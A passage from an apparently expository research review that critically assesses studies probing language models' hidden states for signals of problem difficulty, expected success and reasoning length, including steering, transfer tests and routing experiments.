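Steering towards "easy" raised accuracy at every level of difficulty, with the best results at −3. It also shortened answers and led the model to write more Python code. Steering towards "hard" lengthened answers and mostly lowered accuracy on medium and hard problems, though +1 helped on the hard ones.

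Steering toward "easy" raised the model's accuracy on hard problems. If the model used this direction to set how much work it did, the steering should have made it think too little and fail more often. The example that Lugoloobi and Russell print suggests another explanation. Without steering, the model repeated a single word until it ran out of space. With steering at −3, it wrote a short solution in the style of a Python program and reached the correct answer. Breaking such loops would both shorten answers and raise accuracy, even if the direction had nothing to do with difficulty.

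Escaping loops can't explain all of the gain, since the same unsteered model solved 64.7% of MATH500 in another of their experiments. To separate the two explanations, they would need to look only at problems where the unsteered model finished normally. If steering still shortened those answers, and by more than a random vector of the same length did, the case for a difficulty estimate would be much stronger. They report neither comparison, and they steered only one model. For now, escaping loops seems the more likely explanation for most of the gain.

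Lugoloobi and Russell also trained the same small model with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers, and refitted the probes at every step. Training raised the model's accuracy on MATH500 from 64.7% to a peak of 76.2%. The AMC probes stayed about as good or improved, while the GSM8K probes got worse in the early and middle layers, in places losing half their correlation. Accuracy tended to be higher at steps where the AMC probes were better and lower where the GSM8K probes were better, even after they removed the overall trend. They conclude that training amplifies the signal of human difficulty. However, this was a single training run, and models a step apart are nearly identical, so the reported significance (p < 0.001 for AMC) overstates the evidence.

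### Topic, length and uncertainty

Lee, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models*, included controls that the 60-model study lacked. They fitted probes on DeepMath, a set of mostly olympiad-style problems with difficulty levels from 3 to 9, which they describe as human annotations. They then examined how much of the probe's ranking remained after accounting for three simpler predictors: problem topic, prompt length, and the entropy of the first token. Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, so it is high when the model is unsure how to begin.

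A partial correlation measures this by removing what the simpler predictors explain from both the probe's ranking and the true ranking, then correlating what is left.

| Correlation with difficulty | Qwen2.5 7B | DeepSeek-R1 distilled 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| First-token entropy | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| Prompt length | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Probe, after all three controls | 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.29 |

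Lee and colleagues emphasise that the probe's correlation stays positive after the controls, but the size of the drop is at least as important. The correlation falls almost to zero in Qwen and by half even in the best of the three models.

If the raw correlation is r and the partial correlation is p, and both come from the same problems, the controls account for at least (r² − p²) / (1 − p²) of the variation in the difficulty ranking. This minimum is 71% for Qwen, 69% for the distilled model and 64% for Llama. In Llama, entropy and prompt length correlate only weakly with difficulty, so topic almost certainly accounts for most of what the controls explain. A person could therefore make a good guess at a DeepMath problem's difficulty from its topic alone.

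The probe's reading can still be informative, because some topics are harder than others and a model that judged difficulty by topic would often be right. But a direction that mostly encodes mathematical topic is unlikely to predict the difficulty of a bug report or a web question.

#### A transfer test within mathematics

Lee and colleagues also tested transfer by applying the DeepMath probes unchanged to MATH500, where each problem has a difficulty level from 1 to 5. The Spearman correlations were 0.47 for Qwen, 0.25 for the distilled model and 0.41 for Llama. All are clearly above zero but well below the 0.82 to 0.87 that the same probes reached on DeepMath. Lee and colleagues don't report a probe fitted on MATH500 itself, which would show how much of the drop comes from failed transfer and how much from the coarser labels.

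The scores hardly changed when computed separately within each of MATH500's seven subjects and then averaged (0.49, 0.22 and 0.43). So the probes do more than distinguish algebra from geometry, at least in Qwen and Llama. But the subjects are broad, and a probe could still rely on finer differences in topic within each. This is the best evidence so far that a difficulty direction can still predict difficulty on a different dataset, although both datasets consist of competition maths problems.

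#### Attention heads

The researchers also looked for the parts of the model that produce the difficulty reading. The attention step in each layer consists of parallel units called heads. In Qwen's last layer, they picked out four heads that pushed the probe's reading down on easy problems and four that pushed it up on hard ones. As expected, weakening the first group and strengthening the second raised the average reading for the easiest problems from 2.7 to 3.8, while doing the reverse lowered it to 1.6.

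They had chosen the heads by their effect on that same probe, so the shift was close to guaranteed. When they measured the effect with a new probe fitted on separate data, the results were much less clear. In Qwen, the change meant to make hard problems look easy lowered the reading by 0.14, but the same change to random heads lowered it by 0.37. In the distilled model, changing the chosen heads lowered the reading by 0.65, compared with 0.07 for random heads. In Llama, the chosen heads lowered it by 0.27, while random heads raised it slightly. The opposite change to the chosen heads had almost no effect in Llama. Changing the heads also altered the length of the answers, but not in the same direction in all three models. This is weak evidence for a dedicated difficulty mechanism, especially in Qwen, where the heads had looked clearest.

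### The same problems in 21 languages

*A Shared Geometry of Difficulty in Multilingual Language Models* changes the wording of problems in a more controlled way, by using GPT-5.1 to translate about 4,000 AMC problems from English into 20 other languages. The researchers fitted a probe at every layer on about 3,000 problems in one language, then tested it on the remaining 1,000 in every language. They held out the same problems in every language, so no probe was tested on a translation of a problem from its training data.

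In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, probes reached an average correlation of 0.82 when tested in the language they were trained on and 0.78 when tested in a different one. Correlation peaked at around layer 30 for the same language and around layer 16 for a different one. The different-language peak also came earlier in three other models, though in Qwen3 8B both peaks were in the first half of the network, at about layers 14 and 9 of 36.

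In Llama 3.1 8B, using the best same-language layer for transfer lowered the correlation by 0.18, while using the best transfer layer within the same language lowered it by only 0.01. The researchers conclude that the model first forms a language-independent estimate of difficulty and then refines it into a language-specific one. The evidence for refinement is weak, because the later layers improve the same-language correlation so little. The loss of transfer is better evidence that the estimate becomes language-specific. Spearman correlation ignores any constant offset between languages, so the drop means that the direction itself changes between the middle of the network and the top.

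If effort signals followed this pattern across kinds of task, the early layers would hold one shared estimate for the competition problem, the bug report and the web question, and later layers would make it specific to each task. In the split w(task) = u + v(task), the shared part u would dominate in early layers and the task-specific part v would grow with depth. A transfer test run only at the layer where a maths probe works best on maths would then miss the shared part. A simple fix is to run the transfer test at every layer and report both the layer where transfer works best and the layer where the probe works best on its own task, choosing both layers using problems outside the final test.

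Translating a problem is a mild change compared with switching to a different task. A translated problem keeps its topic, numbers, formulas and contest style, so a probe could recognise an elite contest problem in Swahili from the same features as in English. Good transfer between languages therefore shows that the probe doesn't depend on English words, but it doesn't show that the probe measures difficulty in a form that would apply to code. The study also only reads hidden states. Its evidence that models use the difficulty direction comes from the English steering experiment on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, where repetitive output raises doubts about the result.

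### One difficulty scale or two

Each AMC problem has a single difficulty label because the one-parameter formula allows only one, so a probe fitted to these labels could not reveal a second kind of difficulty if one existed. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, published in July 2026, starts from the possibility that there is more than one kind. It estimates difficulty from the answers of language models, not people, so it measures what is hard for models as a group. It is still the closest anyone has come to testing whether a difficulty reading carries over to a new kind of task.

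The study uses 1,040 planning problems across eight tasks. Some tasks concern a single step, such as listing the currently possible actions or working out what an action changes. Others concern everything that could ever happen, such as naming an action that can never become possible. Nine open-weight models answered the problems in three ways (directly, after a chain of thought, or with files for notes), giving 27 sets of answers.

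The researchers compared the one-parameter formula with versions that have several abilities and several difficulties. In the version they prefer, a solver must succeed on both of two dimensions:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ₁ − b₁))) × 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ₂ − b₂)))

The researchers' two dimensions are operational reasoning, which covers single steps, and structural enumeration, which covers searching through everything that could happen. A model that is 2 points above a problem on one dimension and 2 points below it on the other has a 0.88 × 0.12 = 0.11 chance of solving it. If strength on one dimension could make up for weakness on the other, the two differences would cancel and the chance would be 0.50.

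#### How strong is the case for two dimensions?

The two-dimensional version correctly predicted 86.1% of the answers left out of the fitting, compared with 84.7% for the one-dimensional version, and it also gave better probabilities. Adding a third or fourth dimension helped little. A two-dimensional version in which the dimensions could compensate for each other did barely better than the one-dimensional version.

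The study also relies on AIC and BIC, two standard scores that weigh goodness of fit against the number of parameters. Both favour two dimensions, but the BIC result depends on what counts as an observation. BIC's penalty per parameter is the logarithm of the number of observations, and the published values correspond to nine observations, apparently the nine models. If we count the 27 sets of answers instead, BIC favours one dimension by more than 1,100 points, because the two-dimensional version has 2,178 parameters and the one-dimensional version has 1,089. The prediction of held-out answers is better evidence, and it shows a real but small advantage for a second dimension.

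Other results support the distinction between step ability and search ability. Larger models and longer reasoning improved ability on single steps but not on search. Giving Qwen3.5 27B a correct list of everything reachable raised its accuracy on one of the search tasks from 57% to 70%, which increased its estimated search ability and left its step ability about the same. An effort estimate that treated all hard problems alike would be wrong here, because longer reasoning helps with difficult steps but does little for difficult searches.

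#### Reading both difficulties on an unseen task

The researchers then fitted linear probes to predict b₁ and b₂ from the hidden states of two Qwen3.5 models, and scored the probes with the leave-one-task-out test. The table gives the squared error averaged over the two difficulties, so lower is better.

| Predictor | Qwen3.5 9B | Qwen3.5 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states | 3.29 | 2.72 |
| Hidden states, surface features removed | 3.37 | 3.60 |
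| Surface features of the problem alone | 3.81 | 3.81 |
| Task identity | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Hidden states, shuffled labels | 3.99 | 4.24 |

The hidden states give the lowest error in both models, 18% below the task-identity baseline in the 9-billion-parameter model and 32% below it in the 27-billion-parameter model. This is some evidence of a signal that generalizes beyond the tasks used for fitting. Removing the surface features, such as the number of possible actions and the length of the plan, reduces the smaller model's advantage over task identity very little. It removes more than two thirds of the larger model's advantage, so that model's better score depends heavily on those features.

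The task-identity baseline is also weaker than it sounds. The identity of the omitted task never appears in the fitting data, so the baseline has no information about that task and can do little more than predict an average. Beating it shows that the hidden states contain something useful about a new task, but not how accurate the reading is. In the larger model, the typical error was about 1.1 points for step difficulty and 2.0 for search difficulty, on scales where the task averages run from about −1.6 to 1.7 and from −3.2 to 3.6. With only eight tasks to leave out, one or two could also strongly influence the result.

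The researchers report no ranking score within the omitted task, so we can't tell whether a probe would pick out the harder problems in an unfamiliar task or only get the task's overall difficulty roughly right. An operator sorting a queue of bug reports would need it to pick out the harder ones.

The models' answers modestly favour two scales over one. The hidden states don't settle the matter, because the researchers had the probes predict two numbers and never ran the same test with a single difficulty score. They found no overlap between the 50 entries of the hidden state most closely tied to step difficulty and the 50 most closely tied to search difficulty, but overlap was impossible because their rule assigned each entry to only one of the two. A fairer test would fit one probe to a single difficulty score and another to the pair, then compare how well each predicts the models' success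 on the omitted task.

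## The model's own chance of success

Expected success is the model's own chance of solving a problem. Unlike the problem's difficulty for people, it depends on which model receives the problem, and it can change for the same model when a user raises the effort setting. It is also closer to what an operator wants to know. If a customer has a broken program, the model's chance of fixing it matters more to them than how many students could have done so.

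Researchers estimate expected success by having the model answer the same problem K times and counting the correct answers:

estimated success = number of correct answers / K

With K = 5 answers per problem, the estimate is noisy and can take only six values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. If the model solves one problem 90% of the time and another 70% of the time, the harder problem scores at least as well as the easier one in about a third of such five-answer comparisons. With 50 answers to each, this happens less than 1% of the time. A probe scored against five-answer labels can therefore be marked wrong for orderings that are correct.

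The chance of success also depends on what counts as solving the problem. Suppose each attempt has a 40% chance of being right. If one correct answer in five attempts is enough, the chance of success is 92%. If the model has to submit its most common answer out of five, the chance is about one third when the wrong answers are all the same and about two thirds when they all differ.

### Human difficulty and success on the same problems

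In February 2026, Lugoloobi and colleagues compared probes for human difficulty and for expected success on the same AMC competition problems. They fitted each probe on 640 problems, used 160 more to choose the layer and token position, and scored the chosen probe once on another 2,975. The human difficulty labels were the exam-based scores that Lugoloobi and Russell had used. For the success labels, they sampled 50 answers per problem from two small maths models. They sampled only five per problem from GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI with three effort settings, because its answers took more compute to generate.

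They also fitted two surface baselines. One uses how often each word appears in the problem, with more weight on rare words, and the other uses only the problem's length. The table gives Spearman correlations.

| | Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | GPT-OSS-20B, low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human difficulty, probe | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Human difficulty, word counts | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
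| Own success, probe | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Own success, word counts | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Own success, problem length | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.19 |

In the two Qwen models, each success label is based on 50 answers, so noisy labels can't be the main reason that the success scores are lower than the human difficulty scores. Human difficulty is also much easier to predict from vocabulary. Word counts alone rank problems by human difficulty (0.72 to 0.74) better than any probe ranks them by success. The hidden states improve on word counts slightly more for success (by 0.15 to 0.19) than for human difficulty (by 0.09 to 0.15).

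Models tend to fail on problems that people find hard, so a success probe might only be picking up human difficulty. Lugoloobi and colleagues checked this by predicting which problems GPT-OSS-20B would get wrong when it submitted its most common answer out of five. At every effort setting, the success probe predicted these failures better than the human difficulty scores themselves did. The correlation between the probe's predictions and human difficulty also fell as effort rose, from about 0.65 to about 0.45. This is good evidence that the hidden states contain some information about the model's own chance of success beyond how hard people find the problem.

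### Why the reading weakens as effort rises

In GPT-OSS-20B, a linear probe's score for predicting the model's success falls from 0.58 at low reasoning effort to 0.40 at high effort. Lugoloobi and colleagues argue that extended reasoning changes how the model represents difficulty, which makes its chance of success harder for a linear probe to extract. A simpler explanation is that the model fails less often at high effort, and the few remaining failures are harder to predict from the question by any method.

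When a model fails fewer problems, more problems share the top label, and these ties lower the highest Spearman correlation a probe can reach. If the labels were only "solved" and "failed", with a share p solved, a probe that ranked every solved problem above every failed one would reach a correlation of only √(3p(1 − p)). GPT-OSS-20B solved 60%, 78% and 84% of the AMC problems at low, medium and high effort, which gives maximum correlations of 0.85, 0.72 and 0.64. The probe's actual correlations are 68%, 69% and 63% of those maximums. This calculation is rough because the real labels have six levels, but it suggests that ties could account for all of the drop from low to medium effort and about half of the drop from medium to high.

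AUROC does not depend on the share of failures, and it falls too. For predicting success by majority vote on AMC, the probe's AUROC drops from 0.79 at low effort to 0.69 at high effort, and the word-count baseline's drops from 0.69 to 0.63. Both lose about a third of their margin over chance. The baseline doesn't use hidden states, so a change in how the model represents difficulty can't explain the baseline's decline. The outcome itself has probably become less predictable. Labels based on five answers add noise, and a failure after many thousands of tokens of reasoning may depend more on an unlucky step than on anything visible in the question.

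The paper's most striking figure is a drop in the probe's AUROC from 0.78 to 0.64 between low and high effort, averaged over three sets of maths problems. On MATH, by far the largest set with 5,000 test problems, the AUROC is almost the same at low effort (0.85) and high effort (0.86). More than four fifths of the drop comes from the 2025 AIME, an invitational contest with 30 problems, where the AUROC falls from 0.73 to 0.38. The model failed only two of those problems at high effort, so the 0.38 is based on just 56 pairs of a solved and a failed problem, of which the probe ordered 21 correctly.

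Lugoloobi and colleagues report that a small neural network recovers part of the loss at high effort, with an AUROC of 0.76 against the linear probe's 0.64. They suggest that the signal is still present in a nonlinear form. But the network's advantage comes entirely from those same two AIME failures, and it does worse than the linear probe on both other sets.

Different versions of Qwen2.5 7B provide better evidence for their explanation. On MATH, the success probe reaches 0.85 in the maths version and 0.84 in the general assistant version, but only 0.74 in a version trained on long reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. Reasoning training may therefore make success harder to read in some models. Without a word-count baseline for that version on MATH, we can't tell whether the hidden states changed or the failures became less predictable. For GPT-OSS-20B, the simpler explanation accounts for most of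 what they found. Sampling 50 answers per problem at each effort setting would show how much of the remaining drop is noise.

### Success on programming problems

They also fitted probes on LiveCodeBench, a set of contest programming problems, counting a problem as solved if at least one of five programs passed the tests.

| Model | Problems solved | Probe AUROC | Word-count AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
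| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 14% | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 15% | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled 7B | 30% | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, all effort settings | 77% to 79% | 0.67 to 0.71 | 0.64 to 0.66 |

The probe's AUROC of 0.91 is high, but word counts reach 0.86, and in the distilled model they beat the probe. The test set has only 341 problems, so each score has a sampling error of roughly 0.03 and several of these differences could be chance. The vocabulary of a programming problem evidently reveals a lot about whether these models will solve it, perhaps because harder problems name harder techniques or come from contests with their own style of writing. The evidence for an internal estimate of success is therefore weaker in code than in maths.

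### Choosing a model with the probe

The main practical use that Lugoloobi and colleagues propose is routing, which means sending each question to one of several models. They fit a separate success probe for each model and choose the model i with the highest value of

p_i − λc_i

Here p_i is the predicted chance that model i solves the question, c_i is the model's average cost scaled between 0 and 1, and λ sets how much cost matters.

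Suppose a small model costs 0.1, a medium one 0.3 and a large one 1, and λ is 0.2. For a hard question with predicted chances of 0.70, 0.85 and 0.92, the values are 0.68, 0.79 and 0.72, so the medium model gets the question. For an easy question with chances of 0.97, 0.98 and 0.98, the values are 0.95, 0.92 and 0.78, so the small model gets it. If λ were 0, cost would have no effect and the large model would get the hard question.

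They tested the rule with five options: a 7-billion-parameter maths model, the distilled DeepSeek model, and GPT-OSS-20B at its three effort settings. On MATH, running GPT-OSS-20B at high effort on every question gave 92.0% accuracy for $40.00. The router matched this accuracy for about $12.60, roughly 70% less.

But most of that saving is available without a probe. Sending every question to GPT-OSS-20B at medium effort gave 91.4% accuracy for $11.78, which is 71% cheaper than high effort. The router is 0.7 points more accurate than this and costs slightly more. With λ = 0, which favors accuracy over cost, the router reached 93.0%, a point above the best single option, and still saved 29%. Lugoloobi and colleagues claim in their conference abstract that routing can exceed the best single model while cutting cost by up to 70%, but the clear gain in accuracy and the 70% saving come from different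 values of λ.

On the other two sets, the usefulness of the probes depended on how much the models differed. On the 30 AIME problems, the router matched the 93.3% accuracy of high effort at 35% to 37% lower cost, while medium effort alone scored 83.3%. On GSM8K, the small maths model alone scored 94.5% for $0.43, and the router reached the same accuracy for $0.47.

The router doesn't predict how much work a particular question will take. Its cost term is a fixed number for each model, the same for a one-line sum as for an olympiad problem. Good routing results are therefore evidence for a readable signal of success, but not of how much effort a question will take.

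### From one kind of question to another

Lugoloobi and colleagues applied success probes across sets of maths problems but did not test transfer from maths to code, a gap they list among their limitations. The table gives the AUROC for MATH and GSM8K and leaves out the tiny AIME test.

| Model | MATH, own probe | MATH, GSM8K probe | GSM8K, own probe | GSM8K, MATH probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
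| DeepSeek-R1 distilled 7B | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low effort | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium effort | 0.85 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high effort | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Even within maths, how general the success signal looks depends on the model and on the dataset used to fit the probe. In Qwen2.5-Math, probes fitted on either MATH or GSM8K, a set of school word problems, work almost as well on the other. In the distilled model, the MATH probe is close to useless on GSM8K. In GPT-OSS-20B, the MATH probe predicts success on GSM8K about as well as a probe fitted on GSM8K itself, but the GSM8K probe does much worse on MATH. This may be because MATH covers a wider range of topics and difficulty, so a probe fitted on it is less likely to rely on features specific to one kind of problem.

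#### From trivia to sums and word problems

In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) looked for a signal in models' hidden states that predicts success on factual questions. They recorded the hidden state at the last token of each question in TriviaQA, a large set of general-knowledge questions, then let the model answer and checked the result. They calculated a direction by taking the average hidden state for questions the model got right and subtracting the average for questions it got wrong. They applied this direction unchanged to five other question sets in six models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. For comparison, they trained a text-only predictor on the same trivia results, using a numerical summary of each question produced by a separate OpenAI model. The ranges below cover all six models.

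| Test questions | Trivia direction, AUROC | Text-only predictor, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| New trivia questions | 0.73 to 0.83 | 0.76 to 0.85 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68 to 0.83 | 0.58 to 0.72 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.73 to 0.88 | 0.66 to 0.71 |
| Simple sums | 0.78 to 0.86 | 0.34 to 0.53 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59 to 0.77 | 0.57 to 0.64 |
| GSM8K word problems | 0.50 to 0.60 | 0.56 to 0.60 |

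The text-only predictor is slightly better than the internal direction on trivia and usually worse on other tasks. We would expect this pattern if the predictor relied on cues specific to trivia while the hidden states contained something more general. The pattern is stronger evidence for a shared success signal than any single transfer score, because it shows that the internal signal still predicts success where surface cues fail.

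The trivia direction's failure on GSM8K may have more to do with familiarity than with arithmetic. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues describe the failure as a split between factual and arithmetic correctness, but that doesn't fit their own results well, because the direction works on sums such as 5 plus 2. Models know more about Charles Darwin than about an obscure wrestler, and more about large cities than small ones, and they have probably seen short sums more often than long ones. In a GSM8K word problem about selling clips to friends, every word is familiar and the hard part is combining the steps.

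The GSM8K test may also have been unusual. The models answered only 11% to 44% of the word problems correctly, which suggests that they had little room to write out their working. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Llama 3.1 8B solves 85% of GSM8K with a chain of thought and 9% without. The trivia direction might predict success better or worse when the model can reason at length. Still, it failed to capture a signal that was present, since directions fitted on GSM8K itself predicted success on new GSM8K problems reasonably well. More trivia questions would not have helped, because fitting on about 2,560 examples worked as well as fitting on the full set of nearly 49,000, and the GSM8K score stayed near chance throughout.

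Directions fitted separately on each of the smaller sets were mostly nearly orthogonal, except those for cities and notable people, and they transferred unevenly between sets. The 70-billion-parameter model had the most pairs of sets with good transfer. This is weak evidence that scale makes the signal more general, because the only other large model was the 32-billion-parameter distilled one.

Some models answered some questions with "I don't know", although the prompt told them to answer in a set format. These questions scored lowest along the trivia direction, below questions that the model attempted and got wrong. The researchers take this as a sign that the direction measures confidence. It probably does to some extent, but they had counted the "I don't know" replies as wrong answers when they fitted the direction, which would have pulled it towards those questions.

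#### Between sets of programming tasks

In his master's thesis, *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation*, Klassert (2026) tested transfer within programming, using LiveCodeBench and BigCodeBench. BigCodeBench requires the model to call functions from existing software libraries. Four open-weight models wrote several programs for each problem, and probes on the final layer predicted whether each program would pass its tests.

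Most of these readings come from after the model has begun or finished the program, so they are not forecasts in the same sense as readings at the end of a request. The timing made little difference, however. For Qwen3-Coder on LiveCodeBench, one type of probe reached an AUROC of 0.90 at the last token of the code and 0.86 at the first token of the reply. Most of the information was available before the model wrote any code, so the probe may largely be measuring how hard the problem is for the model, with the program itself adding only a little. Comparing right and wrong programs for the same problem would separate these two influences. Lugoloobi and colleagues also found word-count scores of 0.84 to 0.86 for two other coding models, which is another reason for caution, although they labelled whole problems rather than single programs.

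Klassert trained probes on one benchmark and tested them on the other, and did the same across programming domains. He concludes that the probes can transfer but lose accuracy by an amount that depends on the setting, and that this loss remains a problem for real software projects. Because these tests all involve code, even successful transfer would not show whether the signal extends to other tasks.

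#### Twenty-five reasoning tasks

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* has the broadest transfer test, with 25 tasks of six types: arithmetic, logical, temporal, spatial, causal and linguistic. But its probes predict something other than expected success.

The researchers ran Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on each question twice, once with an instruction to reason step by step and once with an instruction to give only the answer. They saved the hidden state at every token of the reasoning. Then, in the answer-only run, they replaced the hidden state at the last token of the prompt with one of the saved states and let the model continue. They labelled the saved state "recovering" if the model gave the right answer and "failed" if it didn't. The probe predicts this label from the saved state alone.

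A high reading therefore means that this point in the reasoning contains something that would let the model answer correctly in the direct run. The label does not depend on whether the reasoning reached the right answer. In one arithmetic example, the chain of thought ended in 80 instead of the correct 48, but some of its hidden states still led to 48 when moved into the direct run. On average, 17% of the saved states in Llama and 28% in Qwen were labeled recovering.

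| Average AUROC | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Same task, new questions | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Different task of the same type | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Task of a different type | 0.65 | 0.62 |

In each model, 587 of the 600 pairs of different tasks scored above chance. A pair counts as above chance if its AUROC exceeds 0.5 by any amount, so the averages are more informative. On average, the probes keep about 60% of their margin over 0.5 on another task of the same type and a little over 40% on a task of a different type.

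Position in the reasoning could explain the transfer, because hidden states from earlier tokens recover the answer more often than those from later tokens. To test this, the researchers trained control probes on labels shuffled among hidden states at the same position. These probes could learn only how the success rate varies with position, and they transferred with an AUROC of 0.52 in Llama and 0.51 in Qwen. Position therefore explains very little of the transfer.

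Answer format is harder to rule out as an explanation. Sixteen of the tasks are multiple choice, and a hidden state from just before the model writes an answer letter might predict success in many of them for much the same reason. Arithmetic tasks, the only ones with numerical answers, transferred poorly to other types of task in Llama, with average scores of 0.55 to 0.60. The researchers suggest that arithmetic needs more steps of computation, but the difference in answer format would produce the same pattern.

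They also tested whether a shared direction could improve the answers. For each question, they built a direction from its own recovering and failed states and turned the direct run's hidden state towards it. Accuracy rose from 46% to 85% in Llama and from 52% to 86% in Qwen. When they averaged these directions over all the questions in a task, the gain disappeared, with accuracy at 46% in Llama and 50% in Qwen. Each question's own direction was built with knowledge of which states led to its correct answer, so it may contain much of that answer. What the tasks share helps a probe classify hidden states but, in this form, does not help the model answer questions.

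### How much of the signal is shared

These studies' results are most consistent with a partly shared signal. A direction fitted on trivia predicts success on several other kinds of short question, and a direction fitted on competition maths often works on school maths. Transfer weakens as the tasks become less alike, and in some models it nearly vanishes even within maths. None of the four studies fits a success probe on maths and tests it on code, so it is still unclear whether the signal transfers between the two, which matters most for a model that does both.

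Even if a model used the same estimate of its chance of success across all tasks, that would not be an estimate of effort, since a long sum can be easy and an "I don't know" takes only a few words. In competition maths, though, low confidence and long reasoning tend to go together. Lugoloobi and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-20B writes more on problems that people find hard and less on problems it is likely to solve. They conclude that reasoning length follows human difficulty and not the model's own chance of success, but they don't vary either one while holding the other fixed.

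Low confidence does go with high token use when the model can detect a failure and try again. Suppose each attempt at fixing a bug takes 3,000 tokens and succeeds a quarter of the time, independently of earlier attempts. A model that runs the tests after each attempt and continues until they pass needs four attempts on average, or 12,000 tokens. If it can't run the tests, it stops after the first attempt and uses 3,000. The chance of success per attempt is the same in both cases, so even a probe that measured it perfectly couldn't predict token use without information about whether the model can check its work.

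## How long the model will reason, and how much is left

A model could forecast the total length of its reasoning before it writes the first token. As it reasons, it could also keep a running estimate of how much remains, which might change abruptly when an approach fails or the model finds an answer. The two need separate tests because the forecast can be based only on the question, whereas the hidden states midway through a solution also reflect what the model has written so far.

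Both concern a single stretch of reasoning. An agent task includes many such stretches. Researchers also compare the length of a model's reasoning with the time people need for the same problems.

### Forecasting length from the question

The main evidence for a forecast comes from *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*. The researchers studied QwQ-32B and four models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its larger reasoning model, R1. Each model solved problems from MATH, and the researchers recorded the hidden state at the marker that opens the reasoning. For every layer, they fitted a linear probe to the number of reasoning tokens, choosing w and b to minimise

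Σ (y − w · h − b)² + α Σ |wⱼ|

Here y is the number of tokens the model went on to write, and wⱼ is one entry of w. The first sum measures the error. The second penalises the absolute values of the weights, which sets many of them to exactly zero, so the probe uses only some entries of the hidden state. The researchers set α to 10, fitted the probes on 90% of the problems and tested them on the rest.

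The correlation between predicted and actual length exceeded 0.8 in every model and was highest in the later layers. One distilled model reached 0.84, which is high but still leaves a typical error of about 54% of the spread in lengths, since √(1 − 0.84²) ≈ 0.54.

The researchers did not compare the probes with a text-only baseline. Lugoloobi and colleagues found that word counts alone predict human difficulty fairly well, and models usually write more on harder problems, so the wording of a MATH problem probably reveals a good deal about the length of its solution. The hidden state clearly contains information about the coming length, but it is much less clear whether the model has computed a forecast or only recognised a type of problem that tends to need a long solution.

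### A direction from easy to hard

The researchers averaged the hidden states at each of MATH's five difficulty levels and subtracted the level-1 average from each of the others:

rᵢ = mᵢ − m₁

This gives four vectors, for levels 2 to 5. The cosine similarities between them were around 0.99 in the layers where they agreed best, and the average stayed above 0.9 in the other layers. The researchers conclude that the model has a single direction for reasoning length, and that the distance it moves along that direction sets the length.

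Some of this similarity arises because all four vectors subtract the same m₁. Suppose the five averages lay at the same distance s from a common centre, in mutually perpendicular directions. Any two of the difference vectors would have a dot product of s², which comes entirely from level 1, and each would have a squared length of 2s², so their cosine would be 0.5. If level 1 lay ten times as far from the centre as the other levels, the cosine would be 100/101, or about 0.99, even though the directions of levels 2 to 5 were still perpendicular.

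The lengths of the vectors count against that explanation. They grow with the level, roughly in proportion to the extra tokens the model writes, whereas all four would be about equally long if level 1 were merely an outlier. If a vector doubled in length from one level to the next and the two had a cosine of 0.99, the step between them would have a cosine of 0.96 with the first vector. So there is probably one main direction from easy to hard in MATH. Reporting the cosines between successive steps would have shown this more directly, because they would be −0.5 if the averages were unrelated.

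The direction comes from difficulty labels, however, not lengths, so it could equally well represent human difficulty or whatever mix of topics separates the levels. To connect it with length, the researchers applied their length probe to the vectors and found mostly positive predictions. This result was close to guaranteed, because the product w · rᵢ is the average prediction at level i minus the average prediction at level 1. When harder problems take longer, any probe that gets the averages about right will give a positive number. Their formula also adds the constant b, which should cancel when one prediction is subtracted from another.

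### Steering the length

Steering is a better test. The researchers averaged the four vectors and added a multiple of the result at every layer and every token, with strengths λ from −0.2 to 0.2. Negative strengths shortened the reasoning and positive strengths lengthened it, while the final answer stayed about the same length. *ThinkEdit* (Sun, Yan and Weng, 2025) and similar work had already compared long and short reasoning that a model had written out, and found directions that control its length. The new finding is that a direction taken from before the reasoning begins can also control length.

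Shorter reasoning usually meant lower accuracy. Moderate positive steering raised accuracy on MATH500 by 0.1 to 0.6 points and on the 2024 AIME by 1.3 to 5.8 points. Each of the 30 AIME problems had eight answers, so the largest gain was only 14 more correct answers out of 240.

The researchers also examined how steering changes the length of the reasoning. A model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. Steering towards short reasoning raised the logit of the token that ends it, and steering towards long reasoning lowered that logit. The logits of other tokens changed much less. So the steering vector may only make the model less likely to stop.

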